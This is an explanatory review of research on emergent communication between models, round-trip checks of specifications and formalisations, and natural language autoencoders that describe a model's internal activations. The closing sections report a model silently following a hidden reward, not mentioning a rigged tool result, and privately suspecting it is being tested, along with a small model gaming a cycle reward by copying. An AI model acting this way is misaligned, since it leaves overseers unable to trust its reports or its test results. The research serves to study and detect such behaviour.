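Researchers who study emergent communication have neural networks develop a language by playing a game. In *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018), a sender and a receiver get the same two pictures, such as a beaver and a bayonet. Only the sender is shown which one is the target. It sends one of 100 symbols, which mean nothing at first, and the receiver uses the symbol to choose a picture. Both get a reward if the choice is right. Choosing between two pictures is easier than reconstructing one, since a random guess is right half the time.

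After training, the pair succeeded every time. To check whether the symbols had come to mean things like "beaver", Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the picture data with random numbers, and the agents still succeeded 95% of the time. In a harder version, meant to force the agents to use concepts, the sender and receiver got different pictures of the same two kinds of thing. Agents trained that way scored 83% on pictures and 87% on random numbers.

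Symbols for animals and weapons would be useless for telling two patches of noise apart, so the agents must have been comparing some low-level property of the two inputs. The sender's and receiver's similarity judgments had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with those of the image-recognition network that supplied their inputs. The sender treated two similar pictures of avocados as having little in common, and a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly identical. The agents communicated almost perfectly without sharing any concept that a person would recognise.

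Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, used the noise test as a control in a game with 128 pictures to choose from. Agents trained with both partners seeing identical pictures scored 91% to 93% on new pictures and 43% to 85% on noise. Other agents, trained on pictures cropped, recoloured and blurred differently for each partner, scored about 82% on pictures and 0.8% on noise, which is chance. Some of their symbols matched recognisable categories, such as dogs indoors. Choosing agents by their picture scores alone would therefore have selected the ones with the opaque code. Dessì and colleagues add that failing on noise does not by itself show that the symbols have human meanings.

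### Partners that started with English

Models that start with a human language can drift away from it when they are trained together. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) jointly trained a French-to-English translator and an English-to-German one, rewarding only the final German. The German improved from 16.3 to 24.5 BLEU (out of 100), while the intermediate English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) reports a similar result, in which German gained 11.3 points and English lost 10.2.

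Letting the English drift improved the German very little. When Lee and colleagues froze the first translator and trained only the second, the English couldn't change, and the German still scored 22.4. Adding a reward for fluent English worked better than freezing the first translator or letting its English drift, with scores of 27.7 for German and 25.1 for English in one version. Rewarding fluency alone would still allow "democracy is a political system" as a code for two elephants and a lion, so they also rewarded English that matched a picture of the scene. This raised the English score by about one more point.

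### Partners and strangers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show the same problem in a game with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program trained with itself settles on one of the nine and always scores 1 point with itself. A program trained separately may settle on a different one, so two such programs match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. If both chose the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, they would score 0.9 every time. Hu and colleagues get programs to find it by randomly relabelling the partner's levers during training, which makes any arbitrary convention useless.

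Having many partners can have a similar effect. In *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026), agents communicate about handwritten digits by drawing lines, and the receiver picks the matching image from ten. Agents that trained only with themselves reached 95% accuracy, but only 23% with strangers. Agents from groups of 256 scored 90% with members of other groups. Their drawings had also become more like the images, which Kim gives as the reason strangers could read them, though they still looked highly abstract to the human eye. All the agents had the same architecture, so success with a stranger doesn't guarantee that a person could read the message.

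### Sixteen writers and sixteen readers

Commercial language models mostly train separately, though on much of the same text. Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, tested how well such models read one another. The writer receives an arithmetic expression such as $(A + B) \times C$ and turns it into a short story:

> A bakery makes A white loaves and B brown loaves, then cuts every loaf into C slices. How many slices are there?

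The reader gets only the story and writes the expression. SymPy, an algebra library, then checks whether it is equivalent to the original, so $C \times (B + A)$ counts as correct. If the story had said "A white loaves and B brown loaves, each cut into C slices", a reader might reasonably have answered $A + B \times C$, which is wrong.

A filter rejects most kinds of mathematical notation in stories, but a writer can still spell out the expression in words. One of GPT-5's stories, about basketball, adds free throws and assists to 7 bonus points, subtracts the total from the free throws and multiplies the result by the free throws. This calculation makes no sense in basketball, but the expression was recovered correctly from the story.

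Suau and colleagues used 2,450 expressions with two to eight operators, nested two to six levels deep. Their 16 models included 12 open ones with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial ones, all with extended reasoning switched off. Every model wrote a story for every expression, and every model read all the stories that passed the filter. If $q_{ij}$ is the share of expressions that reader $i$ recovers from writer $j$'s stories, counting rejected stories as failures, then

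$$\text{writing score of } j = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i} q_{ij}, \qquad \text{reading score of } i = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j} q_{ij}$$

In a grid with readers as rows and writers as columns, a model's writing score is its column average and its reading score is its row average. These averages help show whether a fault lies in reading or writing, which a single round trip can't do. Gemma-3-27B's weakness was clearly in writing, where it scored only 3.3%, while its reading score of 23.0% was eighth of the 16 models. It recovered 64.8% of the expressions from Gemini 3.1 Pro's stories, whereas Gemini recovered 4.4% from Gemma's.

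Each average depends on the other models in the grid, so averages can only be compared within the same role. Weak readers pulled GPT-5's average writing score down to 50.2%, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 92.9% of the expressions from GPT-5's stories, the best result in the grid.

Suau and colleagues attributed each failure to the reader if any of the 16 models had recovered the expression from that story, and otherwise to the writer. By this rule, writers caused 73.6% of the failures. The rule favors writers, because a faulty story is cleared if even one reader guesses the expression or repairs the error. But the total also reflects the many weak writers in the grid. For GPT-5's stories, the rule attributes 97% of the failures to readers.

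### Where longer expressions break

Accuracy fell from 88% with three operators to 71% with eight for stories by the commercial models, and from 64% with two operators to 13% with eight for those by open models with at least 8 billion parameters. The shape of the expression also mattered. $((A + B) \times C) - D$ can be told as a running total, but $A - (B \times (C + D))$ requires the writer to interrupt one calculation to finish another.

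GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 95% and 96% of the expressions from Gemini's stories at five levels of nesting, but only 70% and 68% at six levels. Both still recovered about 90% from GPT-5's six-level stories, so the drop probably came from Gemini's writing.

Some of the loss comes from using ordinary language instead of an exact notation. The Qwen3 readers with 14 and 32 billion parameters recovered 85% to 88% of expressions from notations such as JSON, but 51% to 70% from the commercial models' stories.

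### When each model reads itself best

Suppose two models, A and B, each score 95% when reading their own stories and 60% when reading the other's.

| | A's stories | B's stories | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by A | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Read by B | 60% | 95% | 77.5% |
| Writing score | 77.5% | 77.5% | |

All the averages are equal, so they don't identify a weak writer or a weak reader. If each score were simply the sum of one model's writing skill and the other's reading skill, both diagonals would have the same total. Instead,

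$$(95 + 95) - (60 + 60) = 70$$

If models A and B each succeed at round trips alone but fail when paired, they may be following different conventions. For example, A might use "each" to refer to everything listed before it, while B uses it only for the last item.

But the same grid could arise without one. A might set its stories in chemistry laboratories and B in law courts, and each might be weak on the other's subject. A well-read person could follow both. Or each model might leave out the order of a subtraction when writing and restore it correctly when reading, because it defaults to the same order in both tasks. This is reader repair, since the story doesn't encode the missing detail. Testing more readers would help. If most of them recovered 95% of the expressions from A's stories, the stories would be clear and B would be misreading them.

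The real grid looks quite different. These are the results for the four commercial models:

| Reader | Claude Haiku 4.5's stories | GPT-5's stories | Gemini 3 Flash's stories | Gemini 3.1 Pro's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.6% | 79.1% | 56.3% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 91.3% | 64.5% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 89.3% | 60.6% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 92.9% | 62.4% | 88.7% |

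Models averaged 75.1% when reading their own stories and 74.5% when reading another model's. None of the 16 models was the best reader of its own stories. The larger gap across the whole grid, 27.6% for self-reading against 19.2%, is misleading because good writers tend to be good readers. Self-reading therefore usually pairs a good writer with a good reader, while many of the other pairs include a weak model.

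The one exception came when Suau and colleagues repeated the test with 14 models and formulas of propositional logic. GPT-5 recovered 80.4% of the formulas from its own stories, while the next-best reader of those stories, Claude Haiku 4.5, recovered 57.3%. The two scored within about two points of each other on every other model's stories. A private convention would produce this pattern, but most of the other stories may have been too garbled for a better reader to gain any advantage. The two Gemini models, which read arithmetic about as well as GPT-5, also weren't in this test.

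Models can also learn to write more clearly for other models. Suau and colleagues trained ten open models on instructions for assembling coloured objects, then had models without this training read their arithmetic stories. Writing scores rose for nine of the ten, for example from 20.5% to 32.6% for Qwen3-8B. The readers had no part in the training, so a code developed between partners can't explain the gain.

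### From numbers to words and back

A grid compares models with one another, but a tester also needs to know what score a model could get while ignoring its input. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) calculated this score for words such as "likely" and "improbable". They gave each of 19 models a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or phrase for that probability. In a separate request, they asked the same model what number the word or phrase meant. Each model did this five times for each of 30 numbers, and its score was the average distance between the original and returned numbers.

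A model that always answered 50 would be wrong by anything from 0 to 50, depending on the number, and by 25 on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|X - 50| = 25 \quad \text{for } X \text{ uniform on } [0, 100]$$

A model can therefore reach an average error of 25 without any information about the input, much as some programs rebuilt without a description still pass their tests. A model that returns only $k$ different numbers can at best reach an average error of $25/k$, which is 25 for a constant guess ($k = 1$) and 6.25 for four well-placed values ($k = 4$).

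GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5, and GPT-5 was close behind at 4.6. Four models failed to beat the constant guess:

| Model | Average error | Chance of doing as well after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 26.3 | 0.0001 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 | below 0.0001 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 | 0.10 |
| Llama3-8B | 27.7 | 0.009 |

The last column comes from a permutation test. Petridis and colleagues kept each model's answers but randomly reassigned them to the original numbers 5,000 times, then counted how often the shuffled error was as low as the real one. If that rarely happens, the answers depend on the input. Only Mistral-7B's results were clearly consistent with chance. Llama3-8B was borderline: its result passed one correction for testing 19 models but not a stricter one.

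A model can pass the permutation test and still have a larger average error than the constant guess. Suppose it turns 40 into "impossible" and that back into 0, and turns 60 into "certain" and that back into 100. Its answers are in the right order, but their average error is 40, whereas always answering 50 would give an average error of 10.

The four models missed the baseline by less than three points. This is a small margin, because the error from always answering 50 would itself typically vary by about 2.6 points from one set of 30 random numbers to another. The permutation test may also be weaker evidence than it looks if the shuffling treated all 150 answers as independent, since there were five answers for each number.

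Like the translator that swaps "left" and "right", a model that called 80% "unlikely" and read "unlikely" as 80% would score perfectly. Petridis and colleagues therefore also compared the models' numbers for 11 expressions with averages from earlier studies of people. Models and people ranked the expressions in the same order, which rules out a swap of that kind, but the models' numbers were generally higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

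## Specifications and proofs checked by a verifier

Unlike a set of unit tests, a *verifier* covers every possible input. It is a tool that tries to prove that a program meets a *formal specification*, which is a statement of what the program must do, written in a language precise enough for the tool to reason about. Here is a specification and a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

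```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
{ output := []; }
```

The first line names the input and output lists. The second is the specification, which requires that no number in the output is larger than a later one. The third is the whole program, which ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has nothing out of order, so the proof succeeds. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

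*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to show that a valid proof can be worthless. An incomplete specification therefore gives a false pass, which is persuasive because it comes with a proof. Such specifications are common. The paper cites a benchmark whose creators read its specifications by hand and found about a tenth too weak and a further sixth badly translated from the task.

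### Clover's six checks

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023) look for these gaps with Clover, a system that compares three versions of the same program: the code, a plain-English description, and formal annotations that state what the program needs from its input and guarantees about its output. Clover checks each pair in both directions. The Dafny verifier does one of these six checks alone, by proving that the code satisfies the annotations. For the other five, GPT-4 writes one version from another, and Clover compares the result with the original.

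| Check | How Clover decides | Correct programs that pass (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Code against annotations | Dafny looks for a proof | 60 |
| Annotations → code | Same outputs on five test inputs | 53 |
| Description → code | Same outputs on five test inputs | 49 |
| Description → annotations | Dafny tries to prove both sets equivalent | 51 |
| Annotations → description | GPT-4 judges whether they match | 60 |
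| Code → description | GPT-4 judges whether they match | 58 |

Suppose the code sorts correctly but the annotations require only that the output is in order. Dafny finds a proof, and the annotations may also pass the second check, because someone who reads "the output is in order" will probably guess that the program sorts (reader repair). The fourth check should catch the gap, since GPT-4 would turn "sorts the list" into annotations that also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, and Dafny could not prove the two sets of annotations equivalent. Consistent with this, when Sun and colleagues weakened the annotations of all 60 programs, the second check rejected 26 and the fourth rejected all 60.

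A program has to pass all six checks. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs, or 52 when it allowed ten attempts at each check. Most failures occurred because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny. Sun and colleagues also made four faulty versions of each program, by changing the description, the annotations, both, or the code and annotations together. All 240 faulty versions pass Dafny's verifier, but Clover accepted none of them, even with ten attempts.

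Clover also did well on errors that nobody had inserted on purpose. GPT-4 made 20 attempts to write code and annotations from each of the 60 descriptions, and at least one attempt was correct for 41 of them. Clover accepted a correct version of 39 of these 41 programs and no incorrect version of any program. Of 33 suitable programs from another collection, it accepted 24, all of them correct. Six of the nine it rejected had real faults.

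These are early results on short textbook programs. Finding no false passes among 60 programs is compatible with a true false-pass rate of up to about 5%. Clover also requires a description that determines one output for every input, so a description such as "returns the median" is not enough. Sun and colleagues left out the case in which all three versions are wrong in the same way. If the user wanted the largest number first and all three versions put the smallest first, every check should pass.

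Clover's weakest step is GPT-4's comparison of descriptions, which often overlooked missing or added information as long as the two descriptions didn't contradict each other. The check that turns annotations into a description rejected only 24 of the 60 programs with weakened annotations, and only 13 when it had ten attempts.

### Describing a specification without knowing its purpose

Amster and colleagues built a tool based on that link. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, describes a specification in English without seeing the user's request. Another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the description with the request. The researchers tested the tool on Clover's programs and on competition mathematics in three formal languages: Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. About a third of the test items were harmless rewrites, such as a statement with a double negation added, so that a model couldn't score well just by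 detecting edits.

The tool passed 5.5% of the wrong Dafny specifications and 11.6% of the wrong Lean statements. It rejected between 8% and 22% of the right ones, depending on the language. When Claude Haiku could see the user's request, the share of wrong specifications the tool caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, presumably because the descriptions drifted towards what the user had asked for.

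However, direct comparison passed fewer wrong statements than the round trip. Claude Sonnet passed only 4.1% of them when it compared the request directly with the Lean statement, using the same guidance about what to look for. The round trip scored higher overall because it rejected fewer correct statements. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a stronger judge, did about as well with a direct comparison as with a version of the round trip in which it could also see the specification. In both methods, a language model makes the final decision.

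### Translating mathematics and laws

Translating a theorem from ordinary language into a formal one is called *autoformalisation*. Lean can check that the result is well formed and check a proof of it, but it can't check whether the result is the intended theorem. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, give an example from a Chinese university entrance exam, where the task is to prove that a sequence is arithmetic. One model's Lean version lists that conclusion among the assumptions, so the proof is trivial.

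*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Lean accepts a translation that does not match the original statement. An agent based on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks, and Lean accepted 198 of the translations. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of those, or 27%, did not match the original. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did much better when they translated the same statements. A review of their 54 rejected translations found only four real errors, although Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers.

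The simplest round trip translates the Lean back into English and has a model compare the two English texts. Yu and colleagues tried this on exam problems whose formalisations people had labelled right or wrong. The round trip rejected half of the right formalisations, and 7% of the formalisations it passed were wrong. When a model compared the Lean directly with the original problem, it passed every right formalisation, but 27% of all the formalisations it passed were wrong. For every 100 right formalisations, the round trip would therefore pass 50 along with about four wrong ones, while the direct comparison would pass all 100 along with about 37 wrong ones. Amster and colleagues found the opposite for Lean, perhaps because the models differed and most of the errors they tested were planted.

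A formal tool can make the comparison if the round trip has another step. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate the English back into the formal language and compare the two formal versions:

$$x \xrightarrow{\;T_1\;} y \xrightarrow{\;T_2\;} x' \xrightarrow{\;T_3\;} y', \qquad \text{pass if } y \equiv y'$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $y$ its formal version, $x'$ the English written from $y$, and $y'$ the formal version of $x'$. The original texts were 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. A solver searches for a situation in which $y$ and $y'$ give different verdicts. If none exists, $y$ and $y'$ are equivalent.

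Any two proven theorems are logically equivalent, because a proven theorem follows from any assumption, including the other theorem. If logical equivalence were the only test, "2 + 2 = 4" would count as a correct translation of Fermat's last theorem. *ProofBridge* (2025) therefore accepts two Lean statements as equivalent only if a fairly simple proof connects them.

The solver determines exactly whether $y$ and $y'$ are equivalent, but it doesn't compare either with $x$. Suppose a rule requires drivers to stop for a school bus unless it is on the other side of a divided road, and $T_1$ drops the exception. If the model then accurately describes the shortened rule and formalises that description, $y$ and $y'$ are equivalent and the check misses the error. If $T_2$ and $T_3$ always preserved meaning, every formalisation would pass, right or wrong. The accuracy of $T_1$, the translation the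 user cares about, still depends on a language model.

A pass can still be useful evidence, because a rule that is hard to formalise may come out differently each time. But a match proves little compared with a mismatch, which shows that something went wrong, as it does when programs disagree. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the area of law. For the rest, a model diagnosed which step had gone wrong and redid it, which raised the pass rate to between 79% and 86%.

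Across all the repair methods, about 16% of the rules that passed had an $x'$ that contradicted the original or seemed unrelated to it, compared with 29% of those that failed. These classifications came from a small language model that is unreliable on legal text, so the 16% is only a rough estimate of how many wrong formalisations passed. One of the researchers also judged 25 formalisations without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors, so a failure was weak evidence of a bad formalisation.

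Training on a round trip can also reintroduce copying. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (Shebzukhov, 2026), a Stanford course project, rewarded a small model when the English translated back from its Lean resembled the original. The average similarity score rose from 0.51 to 0.67. But sometimes the model's output was so close to English that the translation back repeated the original statement and earned a perfect reward. The reward did not include a check by Lean's compiler, which could have rejected invalid Lean.

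### Explaining a verifier's certificates

Some verifiers produce a *certificate*, a record that shows why a property holds or fails and that another program can check. Banks use certificates as evidence that their procedures follow regulations, but compliance staff may not be able to read them. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) trained two small networks to explain certificates in English and to rebuild them from the explanations.

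Suppose a certificate shows that a loan application can get stuck. It lists the steps before the problem, "Application" and "RiskScoring", and then a loop, "DocumentRequest" and "ManualReview". The writer network turns this into a sentence, copying the names of the steps directly from the certificate so that it can't misspell or invent them. The reader network sees only the sentence and rebuilds the certificate. An ordinary program then splits both certificates into facts, such as "RiskScoring comes before the loop", and compares them. If $\mathcal{F}(C)$ is the set of facts in the original and $\mathcal{F}(C')$ the set in the rebuilt version, the scores are

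$$\text{soundness} = \frac{|\mathcal{F}(C) \cap \mathcal{F}(C')|}{|\mathcal{F}(C')|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|\mathcal{F}(C) \cap \mathcal{F}(C')|}{|\mathcal{F}(C)|}$$

If the explanation put RiskScoring inside the loop, the rebuilt certificate would contain a wrong fact and soundness would fall below 1. But an explanation that leaves things out can still get a perfect soundness score, which is the same gap as in the sorting specification. Omissions weren't usually a problem, since coverage averaged 0.94, but coverage was only 0.66 for one type of certificate.

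Training minimised a sum of errors rather than maximising a reinforcement-learning reward. Errors in reconstructing the certificate counted twice as much as mismatches between the explanation and a reference text. The reference texts, which came from 48 templates, were essential. When Rodriguez and colleagues removed them partway through training, the writer drifted into language that the reader couldn't interpret.

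The researchers tested the system on 420 certificates and counted an explanation as sound only if the rebuilt certificate contained no wrong facts. With the best single setting for generating text, 61.7% were sound. They then generated explanations with 37 settings. For some types of certificate they used whichever setting had worked best on other data, and for the rest they chose the explanation with the highest coverage. This raised the share to 90.0%. The best pair of large language models reached 76.1%, but without a similar choice among many attempts. Choosing explanations by how well the reader rebuilds the certificate also favours any that succeed because of the reader's quirks, so the 90% may overestimate how many are faithful.

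Of the 42 explanations that still failed, 20 gave a step the wrong role, such as putting it in the wrong list. Another 14 left steps out, and eight described the structure wrongly, for example by presenting a loop as the path leading to it. Most were close, with 33 leading to only one wrong fact.

The comparison of certificates is exact, so the only part of the check that still depends on a model is the reader, which was trained together with the writer. Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the two networks had a private language by damaging the explanations before the reader saw them. Shuffling the words cut the share of sound results from 61.7% to 6.2%, and replacing them with random words cut it to zero. This shows that the reader uses the words and their order, but it doesn't show that the reader gives them their usual meanings, so it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the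 networks have no private language. If both networks had swapped the meanings of "before the loop" and "in the loop", shuffling would have done just as much damage.

The reader's performance on the reference texts is a better reason to doubt such a swap. When it received these texts instead of the writer's explanations, it rebuilt 96.4% of certificates without a wrong fact. The texts use the words in their normal sense, though the reader had trained on similar ones. As a further safeguard, Rodriguez and colleagues suggest freezing the reader or replacing it periodically during training. The staff responsible for the procedures said they could understand the explanations, but nobody measured whether a person could recover the certificates from them.

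## Describing a language model's internal state and rebuilding it

A language model splits its input into tokens, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and revises that list in every layer before it predicts the next token. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*. It holds information the model has computed so far that later layers may need, such as the language of the text or a rhyme for the end of a line. Unlike a verifier's certificate, an activation does not consist of facts that an ordinary program can compare.

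Nobody can look up what an activation means, so there are no correct descriptions to train on. A round trip doesn't need them, because it compares the original activation with one rebuilt from the description.

### Predicting one neuron at a time

An early version of this idea dealt with single neurons. A neuron is one number inside the model that rises and falls from token to token. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model:

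1. GPT-4 reads the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a short explanation, for example that the neuron responds to similes.
2. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, reads the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activity at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

The simulator also receives the text, so the explanation only has to supply the rule. The two copies of GPT-4 were not trained together on this task, so they are unlikely to share a private code. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that Bills and colleagues also confirmed that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations.

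Most scores were low. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation scoring at least 0.8. In one layer, the average was 0.147, even on a test that included the passages with the strongest activity. It rose to 0.718 when the researchers searched for combinations of neurons that were easier to explain. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which a short explanation can't cover. A good correlation also doesn't show how a neuron affects the rest of the model. To test that, Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's activity with the simulator's prediction and measured how much the model's output changed, but this stricter score took too much computation to use widely.

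More recently, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can be described concisely after all.

### A verbalizer and a reconstructor

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a system, developed at Anthropic, that describes a whole activation at once. One model, the verbalizer, writes the description, and another, the reconstructor, reads it. Both start as copies of the model under study.

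The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace that token's vector with the activation. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads these paragraphs. A final linear step converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the rebuilt activation.

Let $h$ be an activation, $F$ the verbalizer, $z$ a description sampled from it and $G$ the reconstructor. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

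$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim F(h)} \big[\lVert h - G(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

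If guessing the average gives an error of 0.4 and the reconstructor's error is 0.1, the FVE is 0.75. A reconstructor that ignores the description can score at most 0, so 0 is the baseline, like the score of a model that always answers 50 in the task of turning probabilities into words and back.

Training didn't work when it started from plain copies of the language model, because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a token and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut snippets of text off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They used about 500,000 snippets, according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. The verbalizer learned to produce each list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned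 to produce the activation from the list. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

After the warm start, no summaries are needed. Each training step takes a batch of activations, samples descriptions of them and makes two updates. The reconstructor gets an ordinary regression update, which moves its output closer to the true activations. The verbalizer can't learn that way, because its words are discrete choices, so it learns by reinforcement (for the open models, by GRPO, as CycleCap's captioners did). *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, gives the two parts of its objective:

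$$\text{reward} = -\log \lVert h - G(z) \rVert^2 \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(F \,\Vert\, F_0)$$

Here $F_0$ is the verbalizer after the warm start, and the second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises drift from its style of writing. The logarithm makes every halving of the error worth the same, but it may harm the writing. In informal tests without it, training was slower but the descriptions were better written at the same FVE.

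The finished systems reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, and roughly half of that score was there before any training on the round trip. The descriptions also kept the format of the summaries, with short paragraphs under bold headings. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied that format when asked to imagine a model's train of thought, so some of what reads like a train of thought in the descriptions is just the format.

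### Chalnev's smaller version

Chalnev independently built much the same system for the middle layer of Qwen3-8B and described it in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The warm start used about 50,000 examples, and most of the training signal after that came from 4,000 steps of GRPO. Descriptions were limited to 128 tokens.

As a check, Chalnev described each of 1,000 activations, rebuilt it from the description and looked for the nearest original. This was the correct one 95.7% of the time, even though the descriptions were often wrong. For example, one text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description was of Sarah giving away marbles. Such a description can still pick out one activation among 1,000, because few of the others involve a girl giving away a number of things. Chalnev therefore took the result as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were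 good.

A harder test asked whether someone could answer simple questions from the description alone. GPT-5 read each description and answered, and Chalnev compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to answer one question from the raw numbers:

| Question about the text | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
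| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is the person a man or a woman? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The last result is no better than guessing, but it improved to 78.5% when Chalnev included other languages in training. In arithmetic, the description never gave the right number after a sum with a two-digit answer, though a probe could recover the first digit from the same activation every time.

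Chalnev also had two objections to the method itself. Because the reader is a copy of the model under study, the writer can most easily put it in the right state by copying the original text. The writer can also reason. If an activation indicates that the text is a sum, the writer may solve the sum and include an answer that the activation didn't contain.

Descriptions in Anthropic's version sometimes quote the text word for word, but they can't copy everything, since they have fewer than 500 tokens and many activations came from longer texts. The second objection applies in full, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it the most worrying difference from simpler tools such as probes.

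### Editing a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tested their descriptions in five settings where they knew something the activation ought to contain. The descriptions became more informative during training for all three models (Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6). Some gains were small. On a classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%, so most of that ability came from the warm start. A model with access to the original text would also do well on all five tests, so they can't rule out that the descriptions are good guesses about the text.

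Better evidence comes from changing a description and watching what the model does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Opus 4.6 usually completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break, before it has written any of the second line, already mentions a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, $\Delta$, between the two results. They then added it to the model's real activation at that one token:

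$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\, \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the edit shifts the activation by half its length. At that strength and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and other attempts produced odd phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The model's own behaviour after the edit provides an independent check for private codes, at least for these words. If the verbalizer and reconstructor had swapped the meanings of "rabbit" and "mouse", the edit would have pushed the model towards rabbits.

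Adding anything related to "mouse" might make the word more likely, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this weakness. The system prompt contained a formula rewarding even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, without including any number in the edit. Odd answers became more common than after a random change of the same kind. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and apparently couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

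### Replies in Russian and a wrong tool

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The descriptions of the model's internal state referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". Across five such conversations, each with a different reply language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the upcoming reply and rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

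The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This case study is the most convincing because the descriptions led to a prediction about something outside the model that anyone with the data could check.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. A separate technique, which traces how one part of the network influences another, supported this explanation. But the researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often other evidence fails to support a plausible description.

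### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect when they suspect one without writing so. For each conversation, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response and had another model grade whether each description referred to a test. They flagged the conversation if at least one did. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

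*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports how often descriptions of the model's internal state suggested that it was aware of being tested. They did so on 26% of SWE-bench Verified's coding problems and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, where the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was below 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

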